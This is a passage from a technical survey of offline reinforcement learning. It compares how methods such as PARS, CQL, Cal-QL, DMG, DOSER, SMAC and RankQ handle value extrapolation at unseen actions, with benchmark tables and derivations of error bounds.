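| Method | AntMaze (8 datasets) | Simulated hand (8) | Locomotion (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 20.5 | 64.7 | 58.2 |
| CQL | 40.8 | 54.0 | 60.8 |
| IQL | 50.7 | 69.3 | 59.9 |
| SAC-N | 0.0 | 22.0 | 76.3 |
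| ReBRAC | 60.6 | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| PARS | 81.6 | 79.9 | 77.3 |

PARS's lead is large only in AntMaze, especially the ultra maze, where it scored 66.4 and 51.4 on the two datasets. The best of the ten rival methods scored 22.4 and 14.2. The best methods designed specifically for reaching goals came much closer on the first dataset, with 56.6, and beat PARS on the second, with 54.6. On locomotion, PARS is one point ahead of SAC-N.

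In the ablations with LayerNorm, larger rewards consistently improved the scores. The penalty on impossible actions also helped, but less at large reward scales, and the combination scored highest. The penalty's weight $\alpha$ made little difference within a certain range. On one medium maze, PARS scored about 92 for any $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.1, but 72.5 at 0.0001 and 40.5 at 1.

On locomotion, PARS drops TD3+BC's imitation term, which gives the policy the freedom Yue and colleagues wanted, but it also trains ten critics and has the actor maximise their lowest prediction. The paper reports that the ensemble makes training more stable on locomotion and the simulated hand, and suggests that it corrects errors at unseen actions that lie between recorded ones. The penalty on impossible actions, which are far outside the data, does little to correct these errors. In AntMaze, the number of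 critics made little difference.

An experiment with IQL complicates the explanation of why larger rewards help. IQL keeps unseen actions out of both its targets and its policy training, so the critic's predictions for them shouldn't matter. Yet LayerNorm with rewards multiplied by 1,000 raised IQL's score from 45.4 to 60.4 on one large maze, and from 13.3 to 36.6 on one ultra dataset. As expected, adding the penalty on impossible actions made almost no further difference. The paper's explanation is that a more expressive critic also estimates recorded actions better. Larger rewards may also have helped by enlarging the advantages in IQL's weighting, which then favours the best recorded actions more strongly. In either case, some of PARS's gain from larger rewards may have little to do with extrapolation.

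### Choosing the scale

Extrapolation now depends on the scale of the rewards, so someone has to choose that scale. PARS multiplies rewards by 5 for HalfCheetah, by 10 for the other locomotion tasks and the simulated hand, and by 100 to 10,000 in AntMaze. Even the two ultra datasets, which come from the same maze, use 100 and 10,000. PARS was tuned by comparing scores across about ten combinations of settings, which someone with only logged data cannot do. In AntMaze, at least, the choice is not critical, since a single setting with a scale of 10,000 averaged 78.2 across all eight datasets, compared with 81.6 after tuning. Yue and colleagues' results may also depend on scale, since they gave a reward of 10 for reaching the goal in AntMaze, where the benchmark gives 1.

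The sign of the values matters even more. Reward scaling leaves predictions for unseen actions near their starting point of zero, which is low only if recorded actions have positive values. If every recorded action is worth −50, an unseen action that stays near zero looks like the best choice, and scaling up the rewards widens the gap. The paper acknowledges that PARS works best with positive values and suggests adjusting the rewards to make them positive. This is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but it can change the task when they don't. If a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 to every reward would give it 1 point for each step it stays away from the goal.

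## How much performance caution gives up

PARS trains its critic to give low values outside the data, and most other remedies also treat unseen actions as worse than recorded ones. Some unseen actions are better, and a policy trained this way misses them. Supporters of caution cite a theorem that bounds the lost performance. Opponents reply that neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, and that a critic's predictions just outside the data deserve some trust.

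### What the theory guarantees

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2021) gives the learner an error bar $\Gamma(s,a)$ for each state-action pair. The error bars are valid if, with high probability, every estimated Bellman target lies within $\Gamma(s,a)$ of the exact one. The learner subtracts the error bar from each estimate and takes the action with the highest result.

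A problem with a single decision shows why this works. Let $\hat Q$ be the estimates, $\hat a$ the action with the highest $\hat Q - \Gamma$, and $a^*$ the action that is really best. Then

$$Q(\hat a) \;\geq\; \hat Q(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\geq\; \hat Q(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\geq\; Q(a^*) - 2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

The outer inequalities hold because the error bars are valid, and the middle one holds because the learner chose $\hat a$. The loss is at most twice the uncertainty about the best action's value, however uncertain the other values are. Suppose the data determine the best action's value to within 0.05 and the values of a hundred other actions only to within 1. The pessimistic learner loses at most 0.1. A learner that simply takes the highest estimate can lose up to 1.05, because it may choose one of the hundred.

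Over an episode of $H$ steps, the bound becomes

$$V^{\pi^*}(s_1) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \;\leq\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

where the average runs over the states and actions that the best policy $\pi^*$ would pass through. The dataset therefore has to cover only one good policy. A log of an expert's driving is enough, even if it contains no bad driving. (DDPG failed on data of this kind in the imitation experiment on Hopper.) The same proof works with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the learner does almost as well as every policy that the data cover well.

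If the best policy uses unseen actions, its error bars are wide and the bound permits a large loss, so the theorem doesn't establish whether unseen actions are bad. In the single-state example, where the recorded actions stop at 0.4, the straight-line critic's error at distance $d$ beyond them is $d^2$. An error bar of exactly $d^2$ is valid, and a pessimist using it picks 0.5 and loses nothing. An error bar of 1 for every unseen action is also valid, but a pessimist using it stays at 0.4 and loses 0.01. How much performance caution gives up therefore depends on how tight a valid error bar can be.

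Jin, Yang and Wang give a formula for the error bar when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They also prove that no method can guarantee a smaller loss on such problems, up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps. Deep critics have no comparable formula. In the earlier ensemble example, the critics' predictions at action 1 averaged 1.14 with a standard deviation of 0.018, while the true value was 0.75. A valid error bar there has to be at least 0.39, more than 20 times the standard deviation. If the error bar is narrower than the actual error, the first inequality can fail at $\hat a$, and the guarantee then no longer holds. One such error bar can be enough to cause this, since the policy searches for the action where $\hat Q - \Gamma$ is highest. CQL's penalty isn't a valid error bar either, because it doesn't measure uncertainty.

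### CQL as the share of random data rises

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked for performance lost to caution in data that mix good and bad behaviour. They built datasets of a million transitions for HalfCheetah and Walker2d from random and expert behaviour, and raised the random share from 50% to 90%. CQL's scores fell as the random share rose. This is expected, because the expert's actions become rare and CQL's penalty lowers the values of rare actions.

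But the expert data also shrank from 500,000 transitions to 100,000, which could lower any method's scores. In the Walker2d mixtures that Gao and colleagues tested, however, their gradient-penalty method stayed at expert level even with 70% random data, while CQL fell well below it, so the remaining expert data were enough to reach that level.

Zhang and colleagues modified CQL in two ways. They multiplied the half of the penalty that raises recorded actions by $1+\delta$, which in a table gives

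$$Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1 - \delta\right)$$

In the earlier example with a common and a rare action, setting $\delta = 1$ raises both changes by 1, from +0.44 and −4 to +1.44 and −3. The average shortfall under $\mu$ drops from 1.78 to 0.78. But a policy that copies the data now has its value inflated by 1 at every step. The theory avoids this by capping $\delta$ in each state at the policy's distance from the data, but the algorithm uses one constant everywhere. When that constant was large, the values tended to infinity and the rewards to zero.

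The other change gives rare data more weight by clustering similar transitions and training more on the smaller clusters. On the HalfCheetah mixture with 90% random data, one of the two clusters contained 95% of the expert transitions and no random ones, so the change in effect meant training more on expert data.

With both changes, scores fell much more slowly on HalfCheetah and Walker2d as the random share rose. On Hopper, the modified method scored about the same as CQL until the random share reached 90%, where it scored slightly higher. On the standard medium data for Hopper, it scored 96.8, compared with 58.0 for CQL. The mixtures can't show how much of the improvement comes from less caution and how much from the reweighting.

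### Limited trust just outside the data

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a network's predictions are useful a short way beyond the data. Consider one gradient step at a recorded action $a$, and a nearby unseen action $\tilde a$. Under continuity conditions they show that

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,\tilde a) \approx Q(s,\tilde a) + C_1\big(y(s,\tilde a) - Q(s,\tilde a) + C_2\,\|\tilde a - a\|\big)$$

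where $y(s,\tilde a)$ is the Bellman target that $\tilde a$ would have if the dataset contained it, $C_1$ lies between 0 and 1, and $C_2$ is bounded. Apart from an error that grows with distance, the step moves the unseen action's value as if the network had trained on that action too.

Their method, DMG, sets two limits on how far to use this. The maximum in the target may include only actions within a distance $\epsilon_a$ of a recorded one. Those actions also receive only a share $\lambda$ of the target, and the best recorded action receives the rest:

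$$y = r + \gamma\Big[\lambda \max_{a' \text{ near the data}} Q(s',a') + (1-\lambda)\max_{a' \text{ in the data}} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

In the single-state example, $\epsilon_a = 0.1$ lets the policy pick 0.5, where the straight-line critic is too high by only 0.01. With $\epsilon_a = 0.6$, the policy would pick 1. The distance limit $\epsilon_a$ thus serves the same purpose as $\Phi$ in BCQ, and someone has to choose its value.

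The share $\lambda$ weakens the feedback loop. In the earlier self-excitation example, raising a recorded value by 1 raised its target by 1.19 through the unseen action alone. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the unseen action contributes 0.30. The recorded actions contribute the rest of the increase, which depends on how closely the network links them to each other.

Mao and colleagues prove two results about the outcome. If predictions near the data really do follow the true updates, DMG's policy is at least as good as the best policy that uses only recorded actions. If they don't, but the critic's slope with respect to the action is at most $K_Q$, its values for recorded pairs exceed those of in-sample learning by no more than

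$$\frac{\gamma\,\lambda\,\epsilon_a K_Q}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda = 0.25$, $\epsilon_a = 0.1$ and $K_Q = 10$, the limit is about 25, compared with 99 at $\lambda = 1$. In this bound, $\lambda$ only scales each new error, although the paper describes it as reducing the discount factor for errors to $\lambda\gamma$. Once an error has entered a recorded value, the second maximum passes it on at the full rate $\gamma$, so $1-\gamma$ stays in the denominator.

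The algorithms only approximate the two limits on the actions. One trains an actor to maximise the critic's prediction together with an imitation term that favours the better recorded actions. IQL uses an expectile to approximate the value of the best recorded action. The table compares the two algorithms' scores, averaged over the datasets of each type.

| Data | IQL | DMG |
|---|---|---|
| Random (3 datasets) | 8.8 | 18.0 |
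| Medium (3) | 64.0 | 82.6 |
| Medium-replay (3) | 70.9 | 81.0 |
| Medium-expert (3) | 95.9 | 105.3 |
| Expert (3) | 104.8 | 107.4 |
| AntMaze (6) | 65.4 | 73.2 |

DMG's gain over IQL is largest where the recorded behaviour is mediocre and almost disappears on expert data, as expected if in-sample learning misses good actions that are absent from the data. But the one-step method in the same comparison averages 74.2 on the medium data, and its critic, like IQL's, trains only on recorded actions, so about half of DMG's lead there doesn't require unseen actions in the target.

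Varying the limits gives more direct evidence. With the imitation term fixed, moderate values of $\lambda$ gave the best scores, while high values raised the predictions and made some training runs diverge. A moderate imitation weight was also best. This matches the test on the large AntMaze, where Diffusion-QL failed with either too much or too little imitation. Mao and colleagues concede that DMG may be too cautious when a network suits the task and generalises well over the whole action range.

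### Sorting unseen actions into good and bad

DMG treats all actions near the data as equally reliable. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to judge each unseen action by the state it leads to. Their method, DOSER, uses two *diffusion models*, networks that learn to remove noise from corrupted examples. One learns the recorded actions in each state, and the other learns the recorded states.

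To test an action, the program adds noise to it, uses the model to remove the noise, and measures the error as the distance between the original and restored versions. The model was trained on recorded actions, so it restores familiar actions well and unfamiliar ones badly. An action counts as unfamiliar if its error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the dataset. In a small navigation problem, this method separated familiar from unfamiliar actions better than an ensemble, which often classified unfamiliar actions as familiar.

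A learned model of the environment then predicts the next state $s'_\pi$ after an unseen action. It also predicts $s'_{\text{in}}$, the next state after the best of ten actions sampled from the model of the data. DOSER labels the unseen action beneficial if $s'_\pi$ looks familiar to the second diffusion model and $V(s'_\pi) \geq V(s'_{\text{in}})$. Otherwise it labels the action detrimental and trains its value towards the lowest possible one, $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Beneficial actions get the target

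$$\eta\,\big(Q(s,a_{\text{in}}) + V(s'_\pi) - V(s'_{\text{in}})\big)$$

where $a_{\text{in}}$ is the best sampled action and $\eta$ is a factor below 1.

DOSER judges an untried action by its predicted outcome, and the environment model has no data on that action either. For the car whose log contains only sharp turns to either side of an obstacle, the model may predict that driving straight ahead ends on the clear road beyond it, if one step carries the car that far. That state is familiar and valuable, so DOSER would label driving straight ahead beneficial, even though it causes a crash. The check for familiar states can't catch the mistake, because it examines the predicted state instead of the one the car would reach.

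The rule also ignores the immediate reward. The true advantage of the unseen action over the sampled one is

$$r(s,a) - r(s,a_{\text{in}}) + \gamma\big(V(s'_\pi) - V(s'_{\text{in}})\big)$$

DOSER uses only the difference in $V$, so an action that gives up 2 in reward to reach a state worth 0.5 more would count as beneficial.

One argument for the method is that predicting one step of motion is easier than predicting a long sum of rewards. The environment model also trains on recorded next states without bootstrapping, so its errors don't feed back into its own training. This argument is good when the physics is smooth but weak near collisions. The theorems don't establish that the model is accurate on unseen state-action pairs, because they assume that its error is at most $\varepsilon$ at every pair. Even under that assumption, with rewards up to 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the unknown constant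 set to 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 allows the critic to be wrong by 99, almost the whole range of possible values. Wang and colleagues name the reliance on the learned models as a limitation.

DOSER averaged 93.2 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 77.6 for CQL. Most of this lead does not come from sorting unseen actions into beneficial and harmful ones. A version that penalised all unseen actions alike averaged 91.6, and one that left the beneficial actions unpenalised but gave them no bonus averaged 92.1. The full method helped most clearly on medium-replay data for HalfCheetah, where the score rose from 58.8 to 63.0. Presuming that all unseen actions are bad therefore lowered the average by less than 2 points. This is a useful estimate of how much performance caution gives up only if DOSER's labels are mostly right, and it applies only when a method can tell accurately which actions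 are unseen.

### The drop when online training begins

Offline training often prepares a policy for further training in the real environment, where it can try the actions it avoided. Performance frequently falls as soon as the online training starts.

Excessive caution can cause such a fall. Suppose a policy's usual action is worth 60, but CQL's penalty, which sets no lower limit on predicted values, has pushed the prediction for that action down to 20. The robot then tries another action, worth 40. Training on the real outcome raises the predicted value of the new action towards 40, and the actor switches to it even though it is worse.

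Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) designed *Cal-QL* to prevent this by setting a floor for the penalty. With $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ as the value of a reference policy, such as the behaviour policy, the penalty becomes

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[\max(Q(s,a),\,V_{\text{ref}}(s))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

Once a prediction falls below $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$, lowering it further no longer reduces the loss. If the reference policy has a value of 50 in the example, the usual action keeps a value of about 50, and the action with a true value of 40 no longer looks better. Complete recordings provide an estimate of $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ without extrapolation, because they contain the discounted reward that followed each state.

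In the single-state example, the floor is about 0.90, the average recorded value. Cal-QL could still keep the predicted value of the best action, 0.5, as low as 0.90 and leave the offline policy at action 0.4. But the prediction would be only 0.10 too low, which online training can correct quickly.

de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, found that the drop persists. They trained critics and actors offline on D4RL tasks and then continued with SAC for 200,000 steps. Performance fell sharply at the switch for Cal-QL in three of four tasks, for IQL in four of six and for TD3+BC in five of six. IQL and TD3+BC don't push down the values of unseen actions, so values that are too low can't be the whole explanation. With TD3+BC, the cause may even be the opposite. SAC has no imitation term, and without one the actor is free to move towards actions that the critic overrates.

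De Lara and Shkurti used more than 10 million samples on a task in which a simulated hand opens a door. Even with this much data, the older methods' performance could drop sharply at the start of online training, despite strong offline scores.

Changing the training rule seems to matter more. On a kitchen task with a robot arm, IQL and Cal-QL avoided the sharp drop when they kept their own rules online, though they then improved slowly. After the same TD3+BC training on Walker2d, switching to SAC led to ten times as much regret (the reward lost relative to the best observed) as switching to TD3. Much of the drop therefore depends on which method comes next, so it is a poor measure of how much performance caution gives up.

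### Matching the critic's slope to the data

de Lara and Shkurti propose a geometric explanation. They gradually changed a network's weights in a straight line from their offline values to their values after online training. In the tasks where a method had dropped, rewards also fell along this line before rising again. Methods that had switched smoothly showed no such valley. Real training doesn't follow a straight line, as they acknowledge, and the comparison covers three tasks, so it is a correlation and doesn't establish a cause.

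Their remedy uses a property of SAC's optimum. If $\alpha$ is the weight of SAC's bonus for varied actions, the best policy under that objective satisfies

$$\nabla_a \log \pi^*(a|s) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla_a Q^*(s,a)$$

The left side is the *score*, the direction in which the action becomes more likely. *SMAC* (for score-matched actor-critic) adds a term to the critic's loss that makes its slope proportional to the score of the recorded actions:

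$$\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\big\|\nabla_a Q(s,a) - \alpha(s)\,\nabla_a \log \beta^+(a|s)\big\|^2\Big]$$

A diffusion model estimates the score of $\beta^+$, the distribution of actions from the most successful recordings. Half of the sampled actions come from the policy and half from the whole permitted range.

If the successful actions follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their score is $(m-a)/\sigma^2$. A critic that matches it exactly has the form

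$$Q(s,a) = \text{constant} - \frac{\alpha(s)\,(a-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

which peaks at $m$ and falls on both sides. SMAC is still cautious, then, since it presumes that actions get worse with distance from successful ones. It differs from CQL in prescribing a gentle slope back towards the data, which an online method can follow.

SMAC's performance did not drop initially with SAC in any of the six tasks. The table shows regret over online training, averaged over the tasks after rescaling each task's regret so that the lowest observed value is 0 and the highest is 1.

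| Offline method | Then SAC | Then TD3 | Then TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Cal-QL or CQL | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| IQL | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| TD3+BC | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Across all combinations, SMAC had the lowest regret in four tasks, by 34% to 58%. Cal-QL or CQL followed by SAC did slightly better on Hopper, as did TD3+BC followed by TD3 on Walker2d. SMAC's offline phase takes about twice as long as Cal-QL's, but giving Cal-QL and IQL the extra training time did not close the gap in the kitchen task.

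### Ranking actions by closeness to success

Choi and Xu (2026), in *RankQ*, criticise CQL and Cal-QL for rating recorded actions above the policy's own, even when the recorded attempt failed. If 80% of the recorded attempts failed, most of the actions these methods favour are bad examples.

*RankQ* replaces the penalty with a set of comparisons. For an action from a successful attempt, the program creates worse versions by adding a little noise, adding twice as much noise, drawing a random action, and borrowing an action from an unrelated state. The recorded action should rank above all of them, the slightly noisy version above the noisier one, and the noisier one above the random action. An action from a failed attempt only has to rank above a random one. Each comparison between a preferred action $a^+$ and another action $a^-$ adds the loss

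$$\log\big(1 + \exp(Q(s,a^-) - Q(s,a^+))\big)$$

The pressure on the two values fades as the preferred action's value rises above the other, from 0.5 when they are equal to 0.007 when the preferred action is ahead by 5.

These rankings also assume that actions closer to a successful one are better on average. Choi and Xu acknowledge that this assumption may fail where neighbouring actions have very different results, as smoothness constraints fail at a cliff.

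They tested RankQ on a large pretrained model that controls a robot arm from camera images. In simulation, the dataset for each of three tasks was 200 of the model's own attempts. On two of the tasks, only about a fifth of these attempts had succeeded. After 800 further attempts online, RankQ's success rate beat the best rival method's by 9.5 percentage points for putting a carrot on a plate, 40.7 for putting a spoon in a bowl and 64.3 for stacking cubes. Applying CQL's penalty only to successful attempts gave almost no improvement on cube stacking, so RankQ's advantage doesn't come merely from ignoring failures.

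With far more online practice, Cal-QL improved too, ending 13.7 points behind RankQ at stacking cubes in simulation. On a real robot, the original model succeeded in 43.1% of 72 trials, Cal-QL in 84.7% and RankQ in 88.9%, which is three more trials than Cal-QL. That RankQ policy came from 40% of the way through online training, because the final one had learned to drop the cube from a height, which worked in the simulator but made real cubes bounce. The final policy scored 84.7%, the same as Cal-QL. In these experiments, caution reduced performance most when the recordings were mostly failures and there was little online practice to correct the critic.

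RankQ and SMAC give conflicting evidence on whether a method can remove its safeguards during online training. When SMAC switches to plain SAC, its performance doesn't drop. When Choi and Xu switched from RankQ to SAC, the policy failed on the large AntMazes and got worse on the camera-based tasks. CQL and Cal-QL also failed on the large AntMazes after switching to SAC. SMAC's six main tasks don't include AntMaze, where rewards are rare and an early mistake may leave the policy with no successes to learn from.

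DMG relaxes its two limits gradually. Over a million online steps, its average AntMaze score rose from 73.2 to 92.7, while IQL's rose from 65.4 to 81.7.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Final scores can't show whether a cautious method missed good actions or rightly avoided bad ones, because every method here changes several things at once. A researcher with a simulator can check this directly by restoring a recorded state, taking an unseen action, following a fixed policy from there and adding up the discounted rewards. Yao and colleagues did this in their test of SQOG, but for only two states and with rescaled values.

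A fuller test would repeat the measurement in many states and report the results by distance from the nearest action recorded in a similar state. If the physics and the policy are deterministic, one run per action is enough, so testing a thousand states at ten distances in ten directions would take 100,000 runs. With a limit of 1,000 steps per run, that is at most 100 million simulated steps. The test should also include the unseen actions that the actor selects, because this selection makes the critic's errors larger there than at random actions.

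Three results would matter at each distance: how many unseen actions beat the best recorded one, how far the critic's predictions are above or below the measured values, and how often the critic ranks an unseen action correctly against a recorded one. If few unseen actions are better even close to the data, caution gives up little performance. If many are better and the critic ranks them correctly up to some distance, a method should trust the critic that far, as DMG proposes. If many are better but the critic can't rank them correctly, caution gives up performance that no choice of penalty can recover without new data or a better network.

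The same runs could check DOSER's labels by counting how many of the actions labelled beneficial actually are. Repeating the runs just before and after the switch to online training would show whether a drop in performance starts from values that are too low, as Cal-QL assumes, or too high. Because each run changes a single action and then follows a fixed policy, the test can't reveal a good plan that needs several unseen actions in a row, so it would underestimate how much performance caution gives up.

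## Whether value errors are the main limit, and what the benchmarks can show

Comparing a critic's estimates with simulated returns would show how accurate the critic is, but not how much a better one would improve the policy. A policy can also fail because it was trained poorly from a good critic, or because it acts badly in states missing from the dataset. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which of these problems limits performance most.

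### Separate data budgets for the critic and the policy

The test trains the critic on one amount of data and the policy on another, and varies the two amounts independently. If more data for the critic raises the score and more data for the policy doesn't, the critic is the limit. The test requires value methods that finish training the critic before policy training starts, so it uses IQL, one-step learning (SARSA) and *contrastive RL*, which handles tasks with many possible goals. Contrastive RL trains a classifier to tell states that came later in the same recording from randomly chosen ones. The classifier's output gives the relative chance that the recorded behaviour reaches a goal after a given action.

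They then derived a policy from each critic in three ways. Weighted cloning is the advantage-weighted regression that IQL uses. Behaviour-constrained policy gradient trains an actor to maximise the critic's prediction, with an imitation term as in TD3+BC. The third samples several actions from an imitation policy and takes the one with the highest predicted value. They tested two value methods in each of eight environments, which gave 16 settings, and did 15,488 training runs in total. The table shows six of the settings. The two "exorl" datasets come from policies that explored widely and performed the task badly.

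| Task | Value method | Weighted cloning | Policy gradient with imitation | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exorl-cheetah | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| exorl-cheetah | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| exorl-walker | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| exorl-walker | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| antmaze-large | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| antmaze-large | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |

Policy gradient matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of the 16 settings, counting scores within 5% of the best as equal, and was strictly ahead in 13. On exorl-walker, replacing weighted cloning with policy gradient roughly doubled the score, while switching the value method changed either score by at most 5 points. The value method was decisive only on the large AntMaze, where SARSA's critic scored 0 with every kind of policy.

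Park and colleagues suggest several reasons why weighted cloning does worse. It only imitates, so its actions stay inside the convex hull of the recorded ones, whereas policy gradient can follow the critic slightly outside it. Weighted cloning also uses data inefficiently, because a transition with weight $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight $e^2$, and so a handful of transitions can determine the policy. On a dataset of 100,000 transitions, strong weighting led to severe overfitting.

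The method that evaluates the critic at unseen actions is therefore the better one. Its advantage depends on the critic extrapolating tolerably well just beyond the data, and improving this step makes the critic's errors matter more.

Which component limits performance also depends on the strength of the imitation term. In a version of AntMaze with many goals, policy gradient improved mainly with more policy data when imitation was strong, and mainly with more critic data when it was weak. The 16 comparisons use the best strength for each combination of data budgets, and finding that strength required running the policies.

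### States that the policy meets only when it runs

The same study looked at how far a policy's actions are from those of a near-optimal policy $\pi^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(\pi(s) - \pi^*(s))^2\big]$$

Park and colleagues averaged this error over training states, over held-out states from the same kind of data, and over the states the policy visits. They trained IQL offline on six D4RL tasks and then continued training it online. In many of the tasks, online training reduced the error on visited states while the other two errors stayed flat. The error on visited states was also the best predictor of performance.

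They conclude that offline methods may already learn about as good a policy as possible on recorded states. The flat curves alone aren't enough to show this. Online experience comes from the states the policy visits, so it may not improve the policy elsewhere, and the error can stay flat even when it is high. The measure is also misleading for tasks with several good actions, as they acknowledge. If the expert swerves left around an obstacle, a policy that swerves right has a large error even though it also avoids the obstacle.

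A smaller experiment of theirs is more convincing because it involves no critic. They trained two policies by imitation on the same maze data, one with the original coordinates as input and the other with an invertible transformation of them, so both had the same information. The policies had nearly identical errors on training and held-out states, but one performed much better, and the difference appeared in the states they visited.

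There is also evidence that a critic can contain more than its policy uses. While the finished policy runs, one can move each of its actions a small step in the direction that raises the critic's prediction:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $\beta$ is a step size, and the critic stays frozen. This improved IQL on many of the eight tasks, which would be very unlikely if the critic were useless in those states. But some of the gain may come from familiar states, because IQL's weighted cloning underuses the critic there too.

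If unfamiliar states are the problem, broader data should help even when the recorded actions are worse. Park and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the expert's actions during data collection, and scores generally rose.

### Steering back to familiar states

Another response is to train the policy to return to familiar states. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026) describes several methods that do this. One of them, SCAS (2024), uses a separately trained model of the environment to choose actions with safe outcomes. Jiang, Jiang and Tan object that such methods are only as good as that model. Their own method, DASP, trains one network both to predict the next state and to estimate how common that state is in the data.

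DASP adds noise to a recorded state to imitate drifting off course. The policy chooses an action in the altered state $\hat s$, the network predicts the outcome $\hat s'$, and the actor's objective rewards outcomes that are common in the data. In its ideal form the extra term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat s,\; a\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat s),\; \hat s'}\big[\log d^{\beta}(\hat s')\big]$$

where $d^\beta$ is the density of states under the behaviour policy. The algorithm cuts the reward off at a threshold, so the policy has no reason to seek out the most common state of all. Otherwise it could learn to stay where the recordings spend most of their time, which in a maze may be far from the goal.

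DASP averaged 89.0 on 15 locomotion datasets, against 76.3 for SCAS and 85.7 for RORL. On AntMaze, DASP averaged 68.6 and SCAS 68.5. These scores can't show how much of the gain comes from correcting states. An action that leads to a familiar state is usually a familiar action, so the state-correction term also acts as a policy constraint, and DASP's critic otherwise trains on ordinary Bellman targets. The network's predictions for altered states are also extrapolations, so DASP still relies on a model being right where it has little data. The DASP paper criticises SCAS for the same reliance.

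### What the 2024 study cannot rule out

All three value methods in the 2024 study keep unseen actions out of the critic's targets, so the feedback loop that made DDPG's values diverge on expert data can't start. The study therefore measures what limits performance once a method has contained extrapolation error. It doesn't show that the error is harmless, and Park and colleagues describe the overestimation as potentially catastrophic if a method doesn't handle it.

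The experiment tests whether the critic is the limit by giving it more data, so it can miss errors that don't shrink with more data. Bias from bootstrapping may be one such error. If so, we could wrongly conclude that the critic isn't the limit even if its values are badly wrong.

### Long horizons and a billion transitions

A year later, much the same group reported an error of that kind in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025). They generated datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions for each of four simulated tasks: rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm, two sizes of a button puzzle, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. To remove as many other difficulties as they could, they gave the policies exact positions instead of camera images and kept every test goal within the range of the data. On versions with fewer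 objects, data from the same scripts were enough for near-perfect performance.

Even with a billion transitions, none of the methods tested (plain imitation, IQL, contrastive RL, and soft actor-critic with an imitation term) solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the cube task. Scores often levelled off far below 100%. Making the networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million weights, improved scores on some tasks but did not solve them.

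Park and colleagues blame the number of steps to the goal, and tested this on a *combination lock* with up to 4,096 states in a row and two actions in each. The correct action moves one state forward, the wrong one returns to the start, and every step gives a reward of −1. They trained one critic on the ordinary one-step target and another on a target that adds up 64 recorded rewards before using a prediction, so the second critic's values passed through 1/64 as many predictions. Both critics matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step critic's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates made little difference.

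Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, give a short derivation of why a critic can match its targets and still be wrong. Let $e_t$ be the amount by which the prediction at step $t$ exceeds its one-step target, and $\epsilon_t$ the amount by which it exceeds the true value. True values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so without discounting $\epsilon_t = e_t + \epsilon_{t+1}$. Repeating this up to the final step $H$, where the value is known, gives

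$$\epsilon_0 = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} e_t$$

Suppose the $e_t$ are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Over 4,096 steps, the error at the start has a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{4096} = 6.4$. If every $e_t$ is instead $+0.1$, the error is about 410. The training loss is 0.01 in both cases.

These are value errors, but unseen actions don't cause them, because the lock's dataset contains both actions in every state. A penalty on unseen actions would have nothing to penalise. The result renews support for the view that the critic limits performance, at least on long tasks, but it also suggests that extrapolation causes less of the problem.

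Long horizons are also a problem for the policy, because the best action towards a distant goal can depend on the layout of the whole maze. Park and colleagues therefore tested remedies for both the value function and the policy. Multi-step targets substantially improved soft actor-critic on many tasks. Splitting an imitation policy into two levels, one that proposes a nearby state to aim for and one that moves towards it, helped on a different set of tasks and was needed for any success on the cube tasks. *SHARSA* combines the two ideas. A high-level imitation policy proposes several states to reach $n$ steps later, a critic trained with SARSA picks the best proposal, and a low-level imitation policy chooses the actions. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods with meaningful success on all four tasks, though they did not master all of them.

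### Replies from 2026

Bad recorded actions lower a multi-step target, as they do in CPQL. In a lock with 512 states, a wrong action near state 500 costs about 500 extra steps, and every target that runs through it is too low by about that much. Xu and colleagues approximate the squared error at the start as

$$\frac{H}{n}\,L + \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^2 H^2 \bar A^2$$

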